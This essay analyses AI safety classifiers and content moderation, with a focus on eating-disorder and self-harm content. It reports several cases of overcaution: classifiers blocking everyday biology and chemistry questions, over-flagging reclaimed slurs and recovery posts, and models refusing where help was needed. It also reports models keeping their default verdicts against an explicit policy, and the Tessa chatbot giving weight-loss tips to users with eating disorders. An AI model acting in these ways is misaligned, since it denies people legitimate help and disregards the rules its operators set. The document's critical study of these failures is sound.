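The reduction in compute is better supported than the reduction in refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4. It also describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system. But Cunningham and colleagues counted every query the system flagged, including any it was right to flag. Their rebuilt version of the 2025 system refused only 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about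 a third. The final design also refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

### Changing a rule after training

Once trained, a classifier of this kind takes little compute to run because it doesn't have to process a long rule document with every exchange. Reformatting the rules, such as turning a paragraph into bullet points, also can't change its decisions, because the rules aren't part of the input.

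The disadvantage is that editing the rule document has no effect until someone generates new examples and retrains the classifier. If the bookshop decides that spoilers are acceptable for novels more than 50 years old, the existing examples about those novels become wrong. A language model can replace them much faster than human annotators could, but the developers still have to write the exception, check the examples, choose a new threshold and test the result. The linear probe also needs retraining whenever the developers replace the chatbot, because it depends on the activations of one particular model.

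Changing a trained classifier's rules can take weeks. In August 2026, Anthropic changed a classifier that passed biology questions from its Claude Fable 5 model to a less capable one, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic had drawn the rule broadly because it thought Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. As a result, the classifier also caught everyday questions about symptoms and laboratory results. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules with advice from internal and external experts, then retrained and tested the classifier. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* adds that Anthropic updated the training data.

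In testing, the new version passed on about 85% fewer biology requests. That figure doesn't measure whether the remaining decisions are right, since a classifier that flagged nothing would achieve a 100% reduction. Anthropic checked that the new version still caught harmful content, and it expects some false positives to remain. It also kept some restrictions on purpose. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that virology and toxicology are still off limits, so some legitimate researchers can't use the model for their work.

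Several weeks is much longer than it takes to edit a prompt, but much of the work, such as consulting experts and testing the new boundary, would be necessary with any classifier. A platform that revises its rules once a year might accept the delay in exchange for lower running costs, but probably not one that responds to a new diet challenge every month.

### Categories where people dispute the harm

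Anthropic's results mostly concern weapons, where people largely agree on what a classifier should block. The chemical-weapons rules refer to a treaty's published lists of controlled chemicals, so readers can look up whether a substance is covered. No comparable list exists for content that promotes disordered eating. If a language model were asked to write violating food diaries, its examples would depend on its own interpretation of whether calorie counts are enough for a violation, and the Monash participants disagreed about that.

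The low refusal rates would probably not carry over either. They are averages over all traffic, and few people ask a chatbot about anything close to chemical weapons. On a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers blocked 3.4% that Claude would have answered. If one conversation in 100 were about chemistry, and the classifiers made no mistakes elsewhere, this would add 0.034 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. Food, exercise and appearance are much more common on social media than chemistry is in chatbot conversations, so the same error rate would affect far more people.

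On very difficult chemistry questions, the false positive rate was 26%. Larger classifiers did better on these questions, which suggests that the smaller ones had not learned enough to distinguish advanced chemistry from weapons work. A larger model might also be better at recognising a clinical term or a coded hashtag, but it can't resolve a dispute over whether a recovery diary should include an old hospital photograph, because the people who disagree already know what the photograph shows.

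Sharma and colleagues also tried adding supposedly harmless examples from an automated process that invents disguised requests. Many were so close to the restricted topics that they made the data noisier, so the team left them out of the later system. Leaving them out makes sense for weapons, where most harmless conversations are nowhere near the restricted topics. Harmful content about eating disorders is often subtler, so a classifier trained mainly on clear cases would see few of the subtle cases it most needs to learn. For example, the permitted list for chemical weapons includes "Creating a diet chart", which is safe in that document but would be one of the hardest entries in a rule document on disordered eating.

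Mistakes also have different consequences. A student whose chemistry question Claude refuses can usually find the answer in a textbook, and Anthropic can argue that preventing a catastrophe justifies some mistaken refusals. That argument is weaker for a recovery diary, which may support the people the rule is meant to protect, so a threshold that suits weapons content may not suit this category.

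Some of the techniques should still be useful. A platform can write a permitted list for any category and add the harmless topics that its classifier wrongly blocks. It can also start with a check that takes little compute. A probe adds almost no compute when a model's activations are already available, but a user's post doesn't come with them, so the platform would first have to run a language model on every post.

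The generated examples could also make consultation easier. A platform could ask a panel to vote on a rule and also review a few hundred invented posts near its boundary, each with the language model's label. Clinicians and people who have recovered could mark the labels they reject before anyone trains the classifier. If both groups reject the same label, the developers can correct the rule and generate the examples again. When only one group rejects a label, the platform needs to resolve the disagreement itself instead of accepting the model's label by default.

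## Classifying health-sensitive content

Clinicians and people who have recovered may disagree about a post because they are thinking of different readers. The sentence "I haven't eaten since yesterday" could be a boast, a plea for help, a quotation from an old diary in a recovery story, or an example on a teacher's slide about warning signs. A classifier that detects only the topic would give all four posts the same label. A better one might identify each author's purpose, but it still couldn't predict who would read the post. The recovery story could encourage one reader and convince another that she was never ill enough to need treatment.

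The National Taskforce for Social Media, Body Image & Eating Disorders describes the same difficulty in *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts*, a submission to Meta's Oversight Board. The taskforce brings together Australian academics, clinicians, people with lived experience and charities, including the Butterfly Foundation, which helped the Monash team recruit its focus groups. It writes that "what is harmful for one individual may be helpful for another" and cites a study in which people found Instagram harmful early in recovery but more helpful later, when they could recognise disordered content and unfollow the accounts that posted it.

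The taskforce's recommendations are hard to reconcile with this. The taskforce wants platforms to remove content including extreme diets (which it puts at under 1,500 calories), images that idealise thin or muscular bodies, and some "What I eat in a day" videos. It also wants people who share their own experience to leave out weights, details of what they did and before-and-after photographs. The draft policy allows the post in which a man put an old hospital photograph beside a recent one, but that post would break the taskforce's guideline. The taskforce itself cites research suggesting that censorship may push people towards riskier, less regulated platforms.

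The guideline makes more sense as advice to creators than as a removal rule. A creator who knows about it can usually tell her story without numbers or photographs, but a platform that enforced it would delete posts by people who had never heard of it. The taskforce also proposes measures short of removal, asking platforms to stop showing users under 18 content that depicts disordered eating, and to attach a warning and a local helpline to every post that discusses eating disorders. Topic is a good enough criterion for the helpline, because a helpline number under a dietitian's lecture does little harm.

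### Where published taxonomies put health content

Llama Guard 3 and AILuminate both place disordered eating under suicide and self-harm, and both have a separate category for specialised advice, including medical advice. *From Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025) points out that AILuminate's predecessor, the first MLCommons benchmark, covered this subject narrowly. The benchmark counted eating-disorder content only if it "enables, encourages, or endorses acts of intentional self-harm", and explicitly excluded dieting advice and negative body image, both well-documented risk factors for eating disorders.

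Under definitions like these, a request for a strict diet can fall between the two categories. The person asking may sincerely want to be healthier, so a labeller sees no intentional self-harm, and a meal plan may look too ordinary to count as medical advice. But ordinary advice can be a problem for some users. In 2023, the American charity NEDA shut down Tessa, its chatbot for people with eating disorders, after Tessa began giving weight-loss tips that few people would have objected to in a general fitness app. Winecoff and Klyman recount that the chatbot was meant to choose from a limited set of prewritten replies, but the company that supplied the technology had switched to a generative model without NEDA's knowledge.

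A broad self-harm category also makes failures hard to see. Suppose 5% of the violations in a self-harm test set concern eating disorders. A classifier that missed all of them and caught every other violation would still have a recall of 95%. A developer who cares about eating disorders therefore needs to measure recall on them separately, even if the product uses a single label.

Winecoff and Klyman accept that a light approach can be reasonable where the risk is limited, since people also have an interest in free expression and access to information. They object to using the same broad categories where many users are vulnerable.

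### Turning clinical knowledge into criteria

Winecoff and Klyman interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates for 30 to 60 minutes each to find out what such categories miss. They asked which uses of chatbots and image generators the experts considered risky. Winecoff marked passages in the transcripts that matched known features of eating disorders, such as restriction and purging. She added codes for ideas that earlier research hadn't covered, such as a chatbot that joins in a user's brooding. She and Klyman then grouped the codes into seven categories and sent a draft to the experts for comment.

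The first two columns below come from their taxonomy. The third is an inference about what a classifier would need to know, beyond the output itself, to apply each category.

| Category | Example | What else the classifier would need |
|---|---|---|
| General advice on diet and health | An estimate of the calories in a meal | Whether the user is vulnerable |
| Encouraging disordered behaviours | Suggestions for suppressing hunger during a fast | Usually nothing |
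| Helping to conceal symptoms | Tips for disguising weight loss | Who is asking, if the request has an innocent explanation |
| Creating "thinspiration" | An idealised body that resembles the user | How the user will use the image |
| Reinforcing negative beliefs and comparisons | A rating of the user's attractiveness | How the conversation has developed |
| Promoting excessive focus on the body | A relaxation exercise that emphasises particular body parts | Whether the user is preoccupied with those parts |
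| Narrow views of eating disorders | A picture of a patient as a thin, young white woman | What the system shows in response to similar requests |

Only the category on encouraging disordered behaviours works much like an ordinary content rule. A system that draws every patient as thin and white is biased, for instance, even though a single such picture isn't. A classifier that flagged all general diet advice would flag a lot of harmless conversation. One of the experts, Brittany Matheson, observed that a donut may be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia.

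Clinicians deal with this using information that a classifier rarely has, such as a patient's history, tone and body language. They also respond differently. If a patient asks why she needs so many calories, a clinician may talk about her uncertainty over food instead of debating the number. Another expert, Savannah Erwin, gave the example of someone asking which signs parents should watch for in a teenager. The answer would help a worried parent, but a teenager could use it to avoid being noticed. A rule based on wording can't distinguish the two, because both can ask the question in the same words.

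Expertise doesn't settle every case either, since the 15 experts disagreed about whether weight-loss advice is ever more helpful than harmful. Some problems also appear only once a system is in use. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped build a chatbot with prewritten replies, said that it asked users to name something they appreciated about themselves and praised whatever they said. When clinicians reviewed the conversations, they found that some users had said they appreciated how visible their bones were. The team then changed the design. A rule-writer could easily have overlooked this case because both the question and the praise were kind.

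Winecoff and Klyman's taxonomy lists outputs to look for, but they didn't measure how often AI systems produce them. They began recruiting participants through their own networks and chose not to seek out people with lived experience, partly because discussing the material might have harmed those people. The Monash team did seek out people with lived experience, and added precautions. A developer could use both sets of findings.

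Some evidence suggests that making clinical criteria specific helps. In *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a very small chatbot on four principles each. One copy had vague principles, such as "Ensure access to critical resources", while the other had specific ones, such as an instruction to include relevant crisis resources, with an American crisis line named. Evaluators scored replies to 100 mental health questions on five guidelines. Out of 50 points, the original chatbot scored 13.7, the copy with vague principles 18.3 and the copy with specific principles 24.1.

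Some of what the specific principles required, including crisis resources, also earned points under the guidelines, so part of the gain was predictable. Even the better copy scored only 2.9 out of 10 for providing crisis resources. The experiment trained a chatbot to write replies, and a classifier that judges other people's writing might benefit less. Still, an annotator would also have to guess what "critical resources" means.

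### Varying the person and the request separately

*Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger et al., 2026) tests how much the user's situation matters by varying it independently of the request. Each of the 11,712 prompts joins a statement of context to a request, and each part is either neutral or risky. In a risky context, the user mentions an eating disorder, claims professional authority or says the question is for an ill friend. A risky request might be for a very restrictive meal plan. The researchers gave the prompts to three small open models from 2024, and a clinician who co-wrote the paper judged the safety of 268 responses.

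| Context and request | Example | Unsafe: Qwen 2.5 7B | Unsafe: Gemma 2 9B | Unsafe: Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both neutral | Wants to eat well and asks what to eat today | 4% | 30% | 30% |
| Risky request only | Wants to "eat clean" and asks for a plan of at most 1,000 calories | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Risky context only | Has anorexia and asks whether butter is allowed | 91% | 0% | 43% |
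| Both risky | Asks for the 1,000-calorie plan for a friend with bulimia | 68% | 0% | 39% |

Qwen's results show the effect of context most clearly because it answered every request in the sample. For ordinary requests, the share of unsafe answers rose from 4% to 91% when the context was risky. For example, a person with anorexia who asks about butter may be looking for permission to eat, and even an accurate answer can strengthen her dependence on permission. Part of the increase arose because the researchers deliberately included situations in which clinicians would consider any compliant answer unsafe.

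Gemma avoided unsafe answers in risky contexts mostly by refusing. The clinician rated every full refusal as safe, but the experts Pucci and colleagues consulted warned that pointing an isolated person to a factsheet may not be enough. A "safe" rating in this test therefore doesn't mean the response helped.

The category of risky requests also mixes restrictive meal plans with questions about eating chalk or sand, which the models handled better. This may be why Qwen did worse when only the context was risky than when the request was risky too. A developer who copied the labels "neutral" and "risky" into a rule document would need to separate these cases.

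Pucci and colleagues report that only 44.7% of the rated responses were safe, but by their own counts 153 of 268 were safe, or 57%. The lower figure matches the share of safe responses among those that gave advice, 93 of 208. Their refusal rates for the full set of prompts are also doubtful. Qwen refused none of the 45 sampled prompts with a risky context, yet an automatic detector labelled 46% to 70% of its responses to such prompts in the full set as refusals. Either the sample was unrepresentative, or the detector mislabelled many responses. The researchers checked the detector only on the sample they had used to develop it.

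The clinician's comments are more useful than the totals for writing rules. Some responses first recommended seeing a doctor or dietitian, then gave a meal plan anyway. A rule that required a referral to a professional would pass them.

Pucci and colleagues also searched the responses for signs of "food noise", persistent and unwanted thoughts about food. Their word lists include terms for restriction and calories, but also "apples", "eggs" and "fresh", so almost any answer to a question about what to eat would contain a match. The lists may help researchers compare models, but a classifier that relied on them would only detect that a response is about food.

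A classifier also cannot assume that the context a user states is true. The clinicians told Pucci and colleagues that users may falsely claim a doctor's approval. A rule that depends on users disclosing their illness gives less protection to those who conceal it.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic use clinical advice

AI companies have begun to consult clinicians on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, who wrote ideal responses, rated responses from different models and advised on the company's approach. OpenAI also maintains detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the features of sensitive conversations and of good and bad responses. External mental health experts review its definitions and policies.

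Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses from the updated GPT-5 and earlier models. They found that in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. But the clinicians agreed on only 71% to 77% of verdicts, and OpenAI doesn't report how many responses they judged undesirable, which affects how much they would agree by chance. If they judged half of the responses undesirable, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they judged only a fifth undesirable, they would agree on 68% by chance, and kappa would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

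OpenAI also uses automated tests, in which the updated GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour in 91% of difficult self-harm conversations, compared with 77% for the previous version. An automated grader gives one verdict even where clinicians would disagree, so a good clinician would probably reject some of the responses counted in the 91%. OpenAI doesn't report whether the clinicians disagreed because they read the guide differently or because they had different views about what a frightened person needs.

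The announcement covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI, but doesn't mention eating disorders. In later work, OpenAI has tried to recognise risk that becomes clear only over several messages, as it does in some of Winecoff and Klyman's categories. So far, that work covers only self-harm and harm to others.

Anthropic runs a separate classifier for suicide and self-harm on conversations in its Claude.ai app. When the classifier detects that support might help, the app shows a banner with ways to reach a helpline or a trained professional. The company ThroughLine maintains the list of services, which covers more than 170 countries. According to Anthropic's protocol for such conversations, detection covers people who express thoughts of self-harm, people who want to help somebody else, and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. The protocol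 doesn't mention a classifier for eating disorders.

The choice of a banner affects what counts as an error. This rule correctly flags both a novelist writing a suicide scene and a mother worried about her son, because either might find a helpline number useful. Both would be false positives if the flag deleted the text or suspended the account.

Anthropic's published test results cover Claude's replies, not the classifier. In late 2025, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources when its testers signalled self-harm. Neither result measures how many people at risk never see the banner or how many see it unnecessarily.

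### A policy with four outcomes

A policy can also state the action for each kind of content. Vys' *Part 1* describes a policy on suicide and self-harm for platforms with teenage users, which Vys, a child-safety group, developed with Zentropi, the company that offers CoPE. The policy sorts content into four zones:

- **Zone 1:** remove the content.
- **Zone 2:** keep it behind a warning, and leave it out of feeds, search results and recommendations.
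- **Zone 3:** leave it out of the same places, but without a warning.
- **Zone 4:** allow it normally.

Vys wrote one version for ages 13 to 15 and another for ages 13 to 17, and considered each kind of content separately for each version. Some of the results differ:

| Content | Ages 13–15 | Ages 13–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Active suicidal thoughts | Zone 1 | Zone 2 |
| Passive suicidal thoughts, such as a wish to be dead without any intention to act | Zone 2 | Zone 3 |
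| Education that follows guidance on safe messaging | Zone 4 | Zone 4 |

In the version for younger teenagers, Vys also removes posts in which teenagers try to counsel someone in a suicidal crisis, on the grounds that users that young lack the skills to do this safely.

The middle zones exist because removing content can discourage people from seeking help and can hide stories of recovery. Vys cites research on the "Papageno effect", the finding that stories of hope and recovery can protect against suicide. It considers the effect unproven for younger adolescents, so for them it accepts more wrongful removals to reduce exposure to content that might harm them. Others could conclude from the same evidence that a 14-year-old in recovery needs those stories most. Vys is unusually open about this choice, so critics can dispute it directly.

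The zones control who sees a post, so they mainly protect the audience. If a 14-year-old writes that she wants to kill herself, the policy for her age group removes the post, which may spare other teenagers but does not by itself help her. It may also hide her message from a friend who would have told an adult. A platform would need a second response for the author, such as a helpline notice or a message from a trained person. It would also need to know users' ages. If it adopted only the version for ages 13 to 17, its youngest users would get the looser rules.

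To check how well a classifier applies the policy, Vys had people label more than 1,100 items under both versions. Vys deliberately included extra Zone 1 items because an ordinary sample would have contained too few of these rare cases. The labeled set can therefore be used to measure recall for the worst content, but not precision on a real platform.

### How sure a platform should be before it acts

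Vys chose its zones according to the kind of content. A platform also has to decide what to do when it isn't sure which kind it has. How sure it should be depends on how much harm each of the two possible errors would do.

Let *p* be the probability that a post is harmful. Let C_FP be the cost if the platform acts on a harmless post (a false positive), and C_FN the cost if it leaves a harmful post alone (a false negative). Assume that correct decisions cost nothing.

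- The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × C_FP.
- The expected cost of doing nothing is *p* × C_FN.

Acting is the better choice when (1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN. Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN), so the platform should act when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a harmful post is 20 times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the threshold for flagging is 1 / (1 + 20), or about 0.05. The platform should then flag any post with at least about a 5% chance of being harmful, even if the post is probably harmless. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

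The formula turns a vague dispute about caution into a question that people can answer, though it doesn't supply the number 20. A platform could ask clinicians and people with lived experience how many needless helpline notices they would accept to show one to somebody at risk. If one group answers 50 and another answers 5, the thresholds are about 0.02 and 0.17, and the platform has to decide how to resolve the difference.

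C_FN should include only the harm that the action would have prevented. Suppose the whole harm to a person at risk is 20 times as bad as a needless helpline notice, but the notice changes the outcome for only one in ten such people. If a needless notice counts as 1, C_FN is then 2 rather than 20, and the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.33. A less effective action therefore justifies less intrusion than the seriousness of the illness might suggest. The formula also requires an actual probability, so a classifier score should be checked before it is used as one.

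With more than two possible actions, the platform can compare the expected cost of each. The costs in this example are invented:

| Action | Cost if the post is harmful | Cost if it is harmless | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 20 | 0 | 20*p* |
| Stop recommending it | 6 | 1 | 1 + 5*p* |
| Remove it | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10*p* |

The platform should leave the post alone when *p* is below about 0.07, remove it when *p* is above 0.6, and stop recommending it in between. Without that middle option, it would have to remove every post with *p* above 0.33. Actions like those in Vys's middle zones are therefore useful for content that the classifier can't confidently place, as well as for content of moderate harm.

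### What happens when real cases are rare

Suppose a service carries a million messages, of which 2,000 (0.2%) come from someone at risk. A classifier with a recall of 90% finds 1,800 of these. With a false positive rate of only 1%, it also wrongly flags 9,980 of the other 998,000 messages.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 9,980 | 11,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 988,020 | 988,220 |
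| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,800 of the 11,780 flags are correct, or about 15%.

Whether 15% precision is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. If each flag produces a helpline notice, and missing someone does 20 times as much harm as showing a needless notice, the 1,800 correct notices prevent 36,000 units of harm and the 9,980 needless ones cause 9,980, so the notices are clearly worthwhile. About five or six people see a notice unnecessarily for every person who might need it, and most of them can ignore it.

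Now suppose the platform removes the flagged messages to protect other readers. Removing someone's message harms them much more than showing them a banner, so assume that leaving a harmful message up is only twice as bad as removing a harmless one. The correct removals now prevent 3,600 units of harm, but the wrongful ones still cause 9,980, so the platform would do less harm by removing nothing. With this classifier and threshold, acting on every flag is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 5.5 times as much harm as a false alarm.

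The platform could raise the threshold for removal and keep the lower one for notices. If the higher threshold reduced recall to 50% and the false positive rate to 0.05%, the platform would remove 1,000 messages correctly and 499 wrongly. Two-thirds of its removals would be right, but half the messages it wanted to remove would stay up.

Real cases may be even rarer. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a million messages would include 500 real cases, and the same classifier would catch 450 of them and raise 9,995 false alarms. Only about 4% of its flags would be correct. If missing a real case is 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm, even the helpline notices would do slightly more harm than good, and the operator would need a higher threshold or a better classifier. OpenAI adds that such estimates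 may change materially as its methods improve. Counting flags would be a poor way to estimate how common real cases are, since the classifier in the first example flagged nearly six times as many messages as there were people at risk.

The calculation also treats all harmless messages alike, but a classifier is much more likely to flag a recovery diary than a football score. Wrongful removals would therefore mainly affect people who write about illness. Winecoff and Klyman cite research in which people affected by excessive removal of eating-disorder content described feeling erased and having a weaker sense of community, which can make recovery harder. A platform that estimated C_FP from how much a wrongful removal annoys the average user would set its removal threshold too low.

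Human review can prevent many of these mistakes, but checking the 11,780 flags at one minute each would take about 196 hours. A helpline notice can appear immediately, before a reviewer decides whether to remove the message.

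## When the model does not apply the rules as written

Suppose a platform edits its policy to allow old hospital photographs in recovery diaries, and the classifier flags one anyway. The model may still be applying an idea of harm from its training that the new sentence didn't change. It may have matched the photograph to the words of another rule, such as one about visible bones, without accounting for that rule's purpose. Or the verdict may have been partly random, and the same post might pass on a second try. The platform sees the same wrong verdict in each case, but each cause needs a different fix, and rewriting the rule won't help if the model isn't using it.

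### Changing the policy to see whether verdicts follow

Accuracy under a single policy is a weak test of whether a model uses that policy, because most policies prohibit roughly what the model would have flagged anyway. Suppose a classifier labels 100 food posts under a policy that allows calorie counts, and gets 90 right. The platform then bans calorie counts, which changes the correct label of 20 posts. If the classifier ignores the new policy, and 18 of those 20 were among its correct answers, it will still be right on 74 posts. The drop could look as if the new policy is just harder to apply. Counting how many of its labels changed on those 20 posts reveals the problem, because none did.

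The test also has to include posts whose correct label stays the same. Otherwise, a model could do well by flagging more of everything whenever a policy sounds stricter.

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei ran a test of this kind at eBay (*Alignment Inertia*, 2026). They used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and two sets of 500 items. One set contained social media posts that earlier annotators had labelled as hate speech (150), offensive (200) or neither (150). The other contained health claims labelled true, false, mixed or unproven.

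The researchers first asked each model to answer REMOVE or ALLOW without giving it any criteria, which showed what it would remove by default. They then repeated the task under two policies for each subject:

| Subject | Permissive policy | Restrictive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Remove only content that explicitly dehumanises people for a protected characteristic | Remove anything that could be considered offensive or disrespectful, and remove when in doubt |
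| Medical misinformation | Remove only claims that directly contradict established scientific consensus | Remove any claim without clear mainstream support, and remove when in doubt |

Barreto and colleagues measure the override success rate. Under the permissive policy, this is the share of the model's earlier removals that it now allows. Under the restrictive policy, it is the share of earlier approvals that the model now removes. They call the remaining share "alignment inertia". The success rate ranged from 80% for Mistral under the permissive medical policy to 10% for Llama under the restrictive one.

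### Which verdicts should have changed

The measure assumes that the permissive policy should reverse every earlier removal and that the restrictive policy should reverse every earlier approval. But the permissive policy on hate speech still prohibits the worst posts. In the paper's list of correct answers, posts labelled as hate speech are removed under both policies, and posts labelled "neither" stay up under both. A model that keeps removing a hateful post is following the permissive policy, but the measure counts this as resistance.

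Barreto and colleagues report success rates for each class of content, from which we can estimate how many items each class contained. The last column below uses those estimates and counts only the items whose correct answer differed from the model's original verdict.

| Model and subject | New policy | Changed, as reported | Changed, where the label required it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, hate speech | Permissive | 51% | 69% (156 of 227) |
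| Llama, hate speech | Restrictive | 48% | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Mistral, hate speech | Permissive | 73% | 84% (222 of 265) |
| Mistral, hate speech | Restrictive | 58% | 93% (13 of 14) |
| Llama, medical | Permissive | 69% | 80% (56 of 70) |
| Llama, medical | Restrictive | 10% | 17% (22 of 130) |
| Mistral, medical | Permissive | 80% | 90% (174 of 194) |
| Mistral, medical | Restrictive | 67% | 74% (54 of 73) |

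In most cases the resistance shrinks, but Llama's resistance to removing medical claims does not. When told to remove every claim without mainstream support, Llama still allowed more than four-fifths of the false, mixed and unproven claims it had allowed before. This is the paper's best evidence that a model's default behavior can override an explicit policy.

On hate speech, the models often changed decisions they should have kept. Under the restrictive policy, Llama removed 37 of the 99 posts labelled "neither" that it had previously allowed. Under the permissive policy, Mistral allowed 82 of the 149 posts labelled as hate speech that it had previously removed. The override score counts these mistakes as successes, which partly explains why Mistral appears to follow the policies so closely.

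The recount also changes the meaning of a result that Barreto and colleagues call paradoxical. They trained each model further on examples labelled for the new policy. After training on the restrictive hate speech policy, Llama's success rate fell from 48% to 21%. But by the training labels, the training mostly worked, because the model left 94 of the 99 "neither" posts alone and removed 22 of the 28 posts that it should have.

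However, the labels only roughly match the policies, because the annotators sorted the posts before either policy existed and nobody relabelled them. A post in the hate speech class might insult a group without dehumanising it, and the permissive policy would allow that. A post in the "neither" class might still be disrespectful to somebody, and a true health claim might lack strong evidence. The recounted figures are therefore approximate too. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem when they tested CaseLaw by having moderators label every post under both the old and the new policy.

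Both models are also small and old. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested five newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on records of what AI agents had done, and these models clearly responded to the policy they were given. When the researchers replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one, the models changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, and 515 of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe.

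That result eases the concern about inertia, but a judge that became more lenient about everything would also get a perfect score for direction. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 141 of 200 verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 64, so the two models seem to have applied quite different thresholds. Weng and colleagues don't report whether the changed verdicts were correct. Agents' actions also differ from social media posts, where a model's existing tendencies may be stronger.

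### Following the words and missing the purpose

A model can use the policy but apply it in a way that defeats its purpose. Members of some communities have reclaimed slurs and use them with one another to express pride or affection. A rule against hate speech exists partly to protect these communities, but a model that flags slurs regardless of context will silence their members.

Chance and Chang tested this with 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word and a homophobic slur. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and by majority vote about 59% were reclaimed uses. The researchers tested four moderation systems and four general models on the posts, and all of them agreed poorly with the community's judgement. Across the three slurs together, Cohen's kappa was between −0.10 and 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.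 For the n-word, nearly every model scored below 0.

The written policies of the moderation systems suggest different explanations:

| System | What its policy says | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Hate means demeaning or dehumanising people for sensitive personal characteristics | Flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the homophobic slur at high rates, mostly as hate |
| ShieldGemma | Prohibits racial slurs, but permits positive references to a protected group | Flagged too many reclaimed uses |
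| OpenAI's omni-moderation | Hate means expressing, inciting or promoting hate based on characteristics such as race | Often gave reclaimed uses raised scores, and gave many derogatory uses of the b-word scores near zero |
| WildGuard | Has a category for toxic language and hate speech, but no definition of it | Flagged every reclaimed use |

Llama Guard 3's definition wouldn't cover an affectionate greeting between friends, so the model seems to be at fault. ShieldGemma's policy is less clear, because a reader could take its mention of racial slurs to cover every use of one. Nobody can tell whether WildGuard's rules or the model is at fault, because the category has no definition and the output doesn't show which category a post falls under. WildGuard is meant to check requests to chatbots, and these posts were not requests, so its 100% error rate is weak evidence of how well it does that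 job.

The systems also had less information than the annotators. The annotators' question began "Suppose the author is in-group", while the moderation systems saw a post by an unknown author. The same sentence could be friendly from one person and abusive from another, so a model that flags it may have misread the policy or guessed wrong about the author. A better definition can't show whether the author is in-group, but a platform could sometimes provide that information from the author's profile or the surrounding conversation.

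Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study. But the model's average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. The added sentence mostly made the model flag fewer posts, which helped because it had been flagging too many and most of the posts used reclaimed language. It also made the model more likely to miss real abuse.

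A recovery community has a similar problem. Its members may repeat the slogans of pro-anorexia groups to mock them, and a classifier that recognises the slogans could remove the mockery. A platform can test for this by keeping the sensitive words and changing how they are used. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of Twitch's AutoMod filter, used GPT-4o to write empowering or educational sentences around 20 sensitive phrases. One sentence calls ISIS a terrorist organisation and urges people to learn about its dangers.

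### Verdicts that vary for other reasons

Some verdicts depend on chance in how the classifier was trained. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 versions with similar accuracy. On 34% of texts, at least two of these versions disagreed. With a second classifier, of which they kept 16 versions, the figure was 24%.

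Gomez and colleagues overstate this result when they compare it to a judge who decides 34% of cases by flipping a coin. A text counts towards the 34% even if only one version in 35 disagrees with the rest. Any two versions disagreed on about 8% of texts on average, which works out to roughly one version in seven being in the minority on the disputed texts. Still, a person whose post is among the disputed ones could lose it because of a number that no one chose for a reason.

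Versions disagreed more often on texts that had divided human annotators, but they also disagreed on some texts where the annotators were unanimous. The rate of disagreement also varied with the group targeted. In the first experiment, versions disagreed on about 35% of anti-LGBTQ texts and 30% of texts aimed at women or men. In the second, the rate for racist texts was more than twice the rate for texts aimed at women or men.

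These were classifiers of an older type, whose rules are fixed in training. Each version normally gives the same text the same verdict every time, once a platform has picked it. A large language model can give the same text different verdicts even without retraining. Weng and colleagues gave each model the identical prompt three times, on the setting meant to minimise randomness, and counted how often two verdicts on the same item differed. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

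That rate matters for any test of prompt wording, which can also change verdicts. GPT-5.4 Mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts when the researchers reworded a policy without changing its meaning, but it changed 6.8% when they merely ran the same prompt again. Weng and colleagues therefore subtract one from the other:

excess changes = changes after rewording − changes on repetition

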